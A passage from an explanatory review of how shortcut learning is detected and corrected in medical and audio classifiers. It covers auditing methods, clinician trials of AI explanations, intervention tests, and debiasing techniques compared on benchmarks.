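The auditor needs more heatmaps to find a rarer feature. If a fifth of the images in a class have a tag, a random sample of 20 has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of containing at least one tagged image. If only 1% have it, the chance is 18%. Software that sorts all the heatmaps helps most with rare features. SpRAy, which does this, found the aeroplane borders after researchers had inspected heatmaps by hand and missed them. That case shows that explanations can reveal shortcuts people did not suspect, but it does not give a detection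 rate, because nobody knows how many other shortcuts the search missed.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, measured one for sound recordings. They trained networks to recognise five sounds, and for each sound they chose training clips in which it occurred together with a particular background, such as applause with laughter. They then searched for the shortcuts as follows:

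1. Divide each clip into pieces a tenth of a second long, replace some of them with silence, and record how the network's output changes.
2. Use the results to estimate how important each piece is, and silence all but the most important tenth.
3. Ask six audio-language models to describe what remains.
4. Have a language model summarise the descriptions of 30 clips as a few recurring concepts, and keep those that at least three of the six models support.

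The models get no information about which background to detect. To find out which shortcuts the networks had actually learned, the researchers tested each network on clips with and without the background. Each percentage below is the mean of a network's accuracy on the target sound and its accuracy on all other sounds.

| Target and background | With background | Without background | Concepts that the search produced |
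|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | laughter, applause |
| Car and male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | male speech, car engine |
| Liquid and female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | speaking, water splashing |
| Bird and wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog and clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Four of the networks had learned their shortcuts, and the search clearly named three of those shortcuts. For the fourth it produced only "continuous sound", though a person who played the clips could probably have recognised wind. The dog network had not learned to use the clock, and no clock appeared among its concepts. This is some evidence that the search describes the network rather than listing whatever is in the recordings, but it is only one case, and the audio models may easily miss a ticking clock.

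Bolaños and colleagues also tested the search on five networks trained without the chosen backgrounds. They count all five as successes because the right sound was always among the concepts listed, but this criterion allows false alarms. For the applause network, the list also included "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion", all of which an auditor would have had to investigate. The researchers traced the crowd noise to real crowds in the clips and the beeps to music that had been cut short, and they think the models mistook the applause itself for an explosion.

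One of the six audio models, Audio Flamingo Next, named all four shortcuts when used alone. The researchers learned this only after seeing the answers, so they would need to test it on a new set of shortcuts to show that it is reliably better than the group.

For images, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) starts from an attribute that the auditor already suspects, such as a patient's sex. The method compares heatmaps from three networks: the one under audit, one that predicts the attribute, and one trained for the original task on data in which the attribute and the label were balanced. For each image, the software ranks the regions of each heatmap, removes from the first two rankings whatever the third can account for, and correlates what is left. A high correlation suggests that the audited network uses regions that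 reveal the attribute and that the task does not require. The software then groups images with similar patterns.

In one test, the audited network had to detect fluid around the lungs, and 90% of the training images that showed fluid came from women. The maps for the task highlighted the lungs, while the shortcut maps concentrated around the shadow of the breast and other areas below or outside the lungs. An auditor who already suspected that sex was the shortcut could learn from these maps which part of the image revealed it, but one who had never thought of sex would not have trained the second network.

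The study therefore has no detection rate for unexpected shortcuts. Achara and colleagues instead used the groups to pick the 20% of images where errors seemed most likely. These contained well over 20% of the errors in every collection they tried. In one group of face photographs, the network got the hair colour wrong in nine of the ten most typical images, and most of these showed blond men, who were rare in its training data. The researchers needed labelled images to count errors and estimate each group's risk, so part of the success comes from ordinary testing.

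### Doctors who see one case at a time

A doctor in a clinic is less able than any of these auditors to find a shortcut, because she sees one patient's explanation, has little time, and usually can't compare it with thousands of others. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether an explanation would still keep doctors from being misled by a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

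The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

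Diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with an ordinary model and its explanations than without any AI. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and a summary on the patient safety site pslhub.org reports that explanations did not mitigate the harm. The explanations were images, so clinicians had to work out from them that the model's reason was bad. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says researchers still have a lot to do before explanations communicate a model's reasons in a way clinicians can understand.

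Even when a model is sound, much of the benefit people credit to its explanations may come from its predictions. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

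A larger experiment on brain scans was more favourable. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports on this randomised trial in *The Lancet Digital Health*. An earlier preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), describes the same experiment. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced participants looked for bleeding inside the skull in 50 CT scans. They read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

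When the annotated advice was correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A doctor who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 88% of the time. This improvement combines the effects of the prediction and the annotation, but Gaube and colleagues also report that annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and helped most in difficult cases with a bleed.

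They found that rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting incorrect advice. This may be partly because more of the predictions were correct than incorrect. With 40 correct and 10 incorrect predictions, a doctor who rejects 10% of the correct ones makes four mistakes, while one who accepts 30% of the incorrect ones makes three. A model that relied on a shortcut could be wrong far more often at a new hospital, and accepting incorrect advice could then do more harm.

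The annotations also served a different purpose from heatmaps that expose a shortcut. A mark on a scan shows the doctor where to look, and she can check for blood herself, so the mark can help even if it poorly describes what the network computed. The trial is good evidence that annotations help doctors use correct advice, but it did not test whether doctors would notice that a network was relying on a hospital tag.

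Studies of written explanations have had mixed results. Spitzer (2026) reports in *npj Digital Medicine* that physicians did 7.2% better when a language model explained its diagnosis step by step than when it gave only its answer, and concludes that the reasoning helped them correct the model's mistakes. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that in a study of skin disease, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Every kind of explanation improved the accuracy of people without medical training, but largely because they deferred to the AI. Language models' explanations made them more confident even when the AI was wrong, and they often found vague explanations more convincing than specific ones.

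DHInsights also reports that the written explanations did not significantly change physicians' accuracy but did bring their confidence closer to how often they were right. This may be useful even if their first diagnosis is no more accurate, because a doctor who knows when to doubt a diagnosis can order another test.

The skin study also found that people did better than the AI on images with unusual features or irrelevant artefacts, where a shortcut is likely to mislead a network. But participants relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. The study suggests asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first, so that a disagreement with the network gives them a reason to look for what went wrong.

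## How is a suspected shortcut confirmed and corrected?

When a heatmap highlights a hospital tag, researchers can change the tag to test whether the prediction depends on it. A heatmap can also fail to highlight a feature that the prediction depends on. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) studied a network that detects tennis rackets in everyday photographs. One heatmap seemed to show that the network did not rely on the player. But when they removed the player, the network no longer detected the racket, and when they removed the racket instead, it still detected one. Across photographs that contained both, hiding the people changed the network's prediction 63% of the time.

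### Testing a suspected tag

An intervention test for a hospital tag could go as follows:

1. Write down what the hypothesis predicts, for example that adding the tag will raise the network's output for disease.
2. Choose tagged and untagged scans at random, not just the ones whose heatmaps looked suspicious.
3. Paste the tag onto the untagged scans, and fill it in with matching background on the tagged ones.
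4. Make a control edit of the same size elsewhere in each scan.
5. Run the network on every version, and record both its answer and its numerical output.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Edit | Scans | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| Add the tag | 200 untagged scans reported as healthy | 150 (75%) |
| Control: paste a plain patch elsewhere | the same 200 | 6 (3%) |
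| Remove the tag | 100 tagged scans reported as diseased | 40 (40%) |
| Control: fill in another area | the same 100 | 4 (4%) |

The control edits changed few answers, so the tag itself clearly affects the network's output. If the control patches had also changed 70% of the answers, the network would mostly have been reacting to the editing. Removing the tag has less effect than adding it, probably because many tagged patients also have visible disease, which is enough for the network to report disease without the tag. The 75% is the spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues used.

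Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, recommends a control that uses the same operation as the main edit. To test whether a network relies on a watery background, a researcher would replace the water with land, replace it with different water as the control, and compare the effects on the output. The control matters most when the researcher has picked images with extreme outputs, since almost any large edit will change those outputs.

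Counting changed answers can miss a shortcut when a network has several. Suppose the signs of disease contribute 1 to a score, a tag 0.6 and a dark border 0.6. Each contribution is positive if the cue points to disease and negative if it points to health, and the network reports disease when the total is above zero. A diseased patient for whom all three cues point to disease scores 2.2. Reversing the tag or the border alone lowers the score to 1, which leaves the answer unchanged, but reversing both lowers it to −0.2. The score still shows the effect of each shortcut, because reversing either one lowers it by 1.2. Alavi therefore ranks suspected shortcuts by how much they change the numerical output.

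### Comparing groups of unedited images

Researchers can also test a network on real images in which the shortcut and the label do not match, such as images of healthy patients with a tag and diseased patients without one. This avoids the risk that an edited image looks unlike any real one. Plumb and colleagues' network detected 86.6% of the rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% in those without. Its rare false detections all occurred in photographs with people.

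The gap could have another cause, such as rackets being harder to see in images without players, but the 63% from the intervention test makes the people a much more likely explanation. The two tests complement each other because an intervention isolates the feature, while a comparison of groups shows how many mistakes the network makes on real images.

An overall score can hide large differences between groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to recognise breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour. In 98% of the training images, cancerous tissue came from one hospital and healthy tissue from the other. The network scored 99.0% on held-out images with the same pattern. On a test set with equal numbers of each combination of hospital and diagnosis,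 it scored 55.3% overall and only 9.2% on its worst combination.

Finding enough images in which the two disagree is difficult. The 200 held-out images included only two from each rare combination. A network that classifies 60% of such images correctly has a 36% chance of getting both right, which would look like a perfect result.

### Scoring recorded attributes with G-AUDIT

Some methods look for possible shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe one called G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed. It gives two scores to each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the clinic that took the image. Utility measures how much the attribute says about the label:

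utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. Detectability measures how well a separate network can work out the attribute from the input. A model can exploit an attribute only if it can detect it, and has a reason to do so only if the attribute helps predict the label.

The researchers tested image height as a possible shortcut in ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images. They first calculated how much information the recorded height gives about whether a lesion is malignant. This utility was 0.050. They then resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so that no network could read the height directly, and trained networks to predict the original height. The detectability was 0.887, close to the maximum of 1. The networks must have inferred the height from something else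 in the images, probably signs of which camera or clinic had produced them.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An attribute with a utility of only 0.05 bits could still harm a model's performance. If malignant and benign lesions were equally common, a mark on 63% of the malignant images and 37% of the benign ones would have about this utility. To estimate the possible harm, Drenkow and colleagues added an easily visible mark to the images, varied its utility, and tested the trained models on images in which its link with malignancy was reversed. When the mark's utility matched that of the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the attribute is perfectly detectable and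 that its link with malignancy reverses completely.

An attribute can seem detectable in an image only because it correlates with the disease. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a made-up attribute. The researchers randomly assigned each image a "yes" or "no", with "yes" more common for malignant lesions, and did not alter the images. Networks predicted the attribute much better than chance because they could recognise malignancy. The apparent detectability disappeared once the researchers controlled for the diagnosis. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate networks for each label when the disease affects how the input looks.

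In HAM10000, a second skin-lesion collection, Pavlak and colleagues ranked image source as the greatest concern, ahead of rulers and pen marks. Mathias Unberath, one of the developers, describes a similar risk in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026). If a cancer clinic and a general clinic use different cameras, and only the cancer clinic puts rulers in its pictures, a model may associate the camera and the ruler with cancer. It may then fail on a smartphone photograph.

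Drenkow and colleagues also audited medical notes for language that stigmatises patients. In two of the three tasks, clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, since all obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of paediatric patients were Black. In intensive care records, attributes such as a missing temperature reading and ventilator use were highly detectable. But ventilator use is a real sign of severe illness, and G-AUDIT gives high scores to good evidence as well as to shortcuts.

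### Shortcut detectives

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for differences in contrast and sharpness, which vary with a hospital's scanners and software. Cropping an X-ray can't remove these differences, because the signs of disease are also patterns of contrast.

Researchers randomly divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two equal groups and altered the contrast or sharpness of the images in one group. They then trained networks, which they call shortcut detectives, to tell the groups apart. None of the X-rays showed disease, so the networks could distinguish the groups only by the alteration.

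Each detector had to pass two tests on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan. In the first, patients with and without the disease came from the same hospitals and the same months, so contrast and sharpness should not have differed between them. The detectors' AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to chance. In the second, the researchers deliberately added a difference between the two groups, and the detectors separated them perfectly.

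Zhang and colleagues then ran the detectives on other collections. On COVIDx, a public collection from the developers of COVID-Net, the sharpness detective separated patients with and without COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detective reached 0.81. Neither detective had learned anything about COVID-19. On three collections that medical professionals had assembled, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

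They also trained ordinary COVID-19 detectors on two of the collections:

| Training data | AUC on held-out images from the same collection | AUC on three outside collections |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The network with the perfect score performed much worse everywhere else. This fits the detectives' findings, but it doesn't show that contrast and sharpness caused the whole drop, because COVIDx may contain other shortcuts.

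A clean result from a detective applies only to the property it learned to detect, and G-AUDIT can score only attributes that somebody recorded. Neither would have flagged the height of patients' shoulders in DeGrave's X-rays unless someone had thought to measure it. More analysis of the same data cannot always make up for this limitation. Alavi cites a proof that two causal explanations can fit the same training data but imply that different features will remain reliable elsewhere. Data from a second hospital won't show which explanation is right either if it shares the shortcut.

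### Correcting the data

The most direct correction is to collect data without the link, as Henry Ford did. Removing the visible shortcut from existing images may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues report that a COVID-19 dataset still contained other shortcuts after cropping the images to the lungs had removed the markers at the edges.

Researchers can also add edited images until the link between two objects disappears. Suppose a collection has 90 photographs with a racket and a person, 10 with only a racket, 10 with only a person, and 90 with neither. Plumb and colleagues' method, SPIRE, makes new images by adding or removing rackets and people until each group has 90. Knowing that an image contains a person then doesn't help predict whether it contains a racket.

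The edits can introduce a new shortcut. If researchers covered the people with grey boxes only in photographs with rackets, every grey box would indicate a racket. Plumb and colleagues therefore designed SPIRE to make edited images equally common with and without rackets, and they measured the results on unedited photographs.

An edit can also remove the evidence along with the shortcut. If software erases both the tag and the signs of pneumonia from a scan but keeps the label "pneumonia", the network learns from a false example. In one of Alavi's simulations, with otherwise perfect data, a single such mistake among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy to zero on the group where the network performed worst. Discouraging the network from fitting every example exactly made it less sensitive to such mistakes.

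Another option is to give rare examples more weight. If 98 scans of diseased patients show a tag and 2 do not, training can count each of those 2 scans 49 times. Group DRO adjusts the weights during training, giving more to whichever group has the largest errors. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group. DFR assumes the network has already learned to detect the proper evidence but gives it too little weight.

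### Correcting the network

In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed penalising a network during training for relying on parts of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant. In simplified form, training minimises

prediction error + λ Σ (mᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ)²,

where mᵢ is 1 for a marked feature and 0 for any other, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the tag model, f = 0.2s + 0.8t, marking the tag adds a penalty of 0.64λ. The intended model, f = s, classifies the first hospital's scans equally well and has no penalty, so training now favours it. The researchers who corrected the sugar beet networks used this kind of penalty for the background around the leaves. It is harder to apply to a colour tint that covers the whole image, because there is no separate region to mark.

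Anders and colleagues, who searched ImageNet with SpRAy, also developed a correction that works on a network's internal activity. They find the direction in one layer that separates images with the shortcut from images without it, much as TCAV does for a named concept. If v is that direction (with length 1), a is the layer's activity for an image, and z is the average activity for images without the shortcut, the corrected activity is

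a + v(v·z − v·a).

Suppose the layer has two numbers, the first for disease and the second for the tag. A tagged scan gives a = (3, 5), and untagged scans average z = (3, 1). If the estimated tag direction is v = (0, 1), the corrected activity is (3, 1), which removes the tag's effect and leaves the disease value unchanged. If the estimate is tilted to v = (0.6, 0.8), the corrected activity is about (1.1, 2.4), so the correction removes most of the evidence of disease and only part of the tag's effect.

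Delzer and Bender call this method P-ClArC. A later version, RR-ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty for responding to changes along v, and does not edit the activity itself.

They also tested counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), in which software alters each image just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher, normally a human expert, then decides whether the true class has changed. If erasing a watermark changes the answer from "smiling" to "not smiling" but the person is still smiling, the altered image goes into the training data with the label "smiling".

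### How the corrections compared with little data

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections on nine image collections. Eight had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and the link between shortcut and label was so strong that their training data contained only eight images from each rare group. In the ninth collection, of ovarian follicles, size was a natural shortcut. Growing follicles tend to be larger, but experts classify them by their layers of cells.

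The table gives each method's accuracy averaged over the four groups. Methods that needed group labels were given correct ones. The "all nine" column averages the published scores across the collections. The cancer column uses a version of the tissue data with only one rare group.

| Method | What people must supply | All nine | Follicles | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | nothing extra | 64.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
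| DFR | group labels for a balanced sample | 68.8% | 82.7% | 81.8% |
| Group DRO | group labels for all images | 71.3% | 79.2% | 81.0% |
| P-ClArC | shortcut labels for a sample | 75.2% | 76.6% | 81.5% |
| RR-ClArC | shortcut labels for a sample | 78.9% | 79.8% | 75.1% |
| CFKD | a judgement on each altered image | 84.1% | 83.9% | 75.4% |

CFKD came first on six of the nine collections, but it was the only method helped by an unbiased network. It made four altered images for every original, and this network, which was trained on balanced data, judged them in place of an expert. Sidney Bender had also helped to develop CFKD. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to retrain on images that the network being corrected had usually memorised already. It did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images from each group.

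CFKD did not improve the network on the cancer data in the table. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, partly because they could not tell whether the altered tissue images were realistic.

In practice, researchers may not know which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to label them with SpRAy, but could not get usable labels for four of the nine collections. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually drew the clusters by hand. In one collection of faces, only 20% of the images that SpRAy put in one rare group belonged there. With SpRAy's labels for the follicles, RR-ClArC scored 68.8%, which was worse than no correction. In another collection of faces, Delzer and Bender had chosen sex as the shortcut, but SpRAy grouped the pictures by background colour, which may be another shortcut.

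### A benchmark with more medical images

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested corrections with far more data. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They selected training images so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases, then reversed the link in one of the test sets. Another task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut.

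They compared simple rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare groups, with methods that change what the network represents. In adversarial training, part of the network tries to predict the shortcut from the internal activity, and the rest learns to make this impossible. Other methods divide the activity into a part for the disease, z₁, and a part for the shortcut, z₂, and minimise

prediction error + λD(z₁, z₂),

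where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. The benchmark included distance correlation and an estimate of mutual information called MINE as measures of D.

| Method | X-rays, original test | X-rays, reversed link | Retina, reversed link | Training time for X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 minutes |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 minutes |
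| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 minutes |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 minutes |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 minutes |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 minutes |

Müller and Berens favour combining distance correlation with rebalancing. On the X-rays, the combination beat rebalancing alone by only 0.01 AUC on the reversed test, well within the variation between training runs. The evidence for it is stronger on the retinal scans.

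The networks' internal activity also differed in ways the AUCs did not show. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could still identify a patient's sex from the disease part of the activity with 67% accuracy. Adding distance correlation reduced this to 54%, close to chance. A network can therefore perform well on the reversed test while still representing the shortcut.

All these methods require knowing the value of the shortcut for the training images. Rebalancing may have done better here than similar methods did in Delzer and Bender's study because there were many more rare examples to repeat. Repeating eight images doesn't expose a network to the full variety of a group.

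### When correcting one shortcut exposes another

Müller and Berens corrected one known shortcut at a time. They cite DeGrave and colleagues' warning that a network may have several redundant shortcuts and switch to another when developers suppress one. According to Alavi, Li and colleagues documented this in 2023 as the Whac-a-Mole effect.

Alavi explains how it can happen in a simple linear model. Suppose the real signs of disease have a strength of 2, a tag 1.5 and a dark border 3. As before, each cue is positive if it points to the right answer and negative if it points to the wrong one. For a patient whose border is misleading and whose tag is not, the total is

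2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5,

so the network is right. If developers stop it from using the tag, the total becomes

2 − 3 = −1,

and it is wrong. The strength of the border has not changed, but the tag no longer happens to cancel its effect. Someone who measured accuracy only on patients with misleading borders would see the correction make the network worse.

For a patient whose tag and border are both misleading, the total improves from −2.5 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, correcting more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group, though it can lower accuracy on other groups. Developers don't have to correct every shortcut. If they correct the border first, the real signs outweigh the tag by 2 to 1.5, and the network is right for every combination of tag and border.

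In simulations, accuracy changed in the predicted direction in 99.4% of 19,200 comparisons. Alavi also reports the predicted pattern in deep networks trained on images with planted shortcuts. These results are good evidence for the mechanism, though real networks may also learn new shortcuts during retraining, which the linear model does not include.

Developers therefore need to repeat the intervention and group tests after each correction, including for features that seemed unimportant before. Alavi's procedure corrects the feature that changes the output most, retrains the model, and tests the remaining candidates again. It stops when none of them changes the output more than a control edit does. With exact edits supplied in advance, it beat methods that use group labels on two standard benchmarks. When software generated the edits, it outperformed ordinary training on five of six benchmarks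 but did worse than it had with exact edits. It can't correct a shortcut unless a person or the software has proposed an edit for it.
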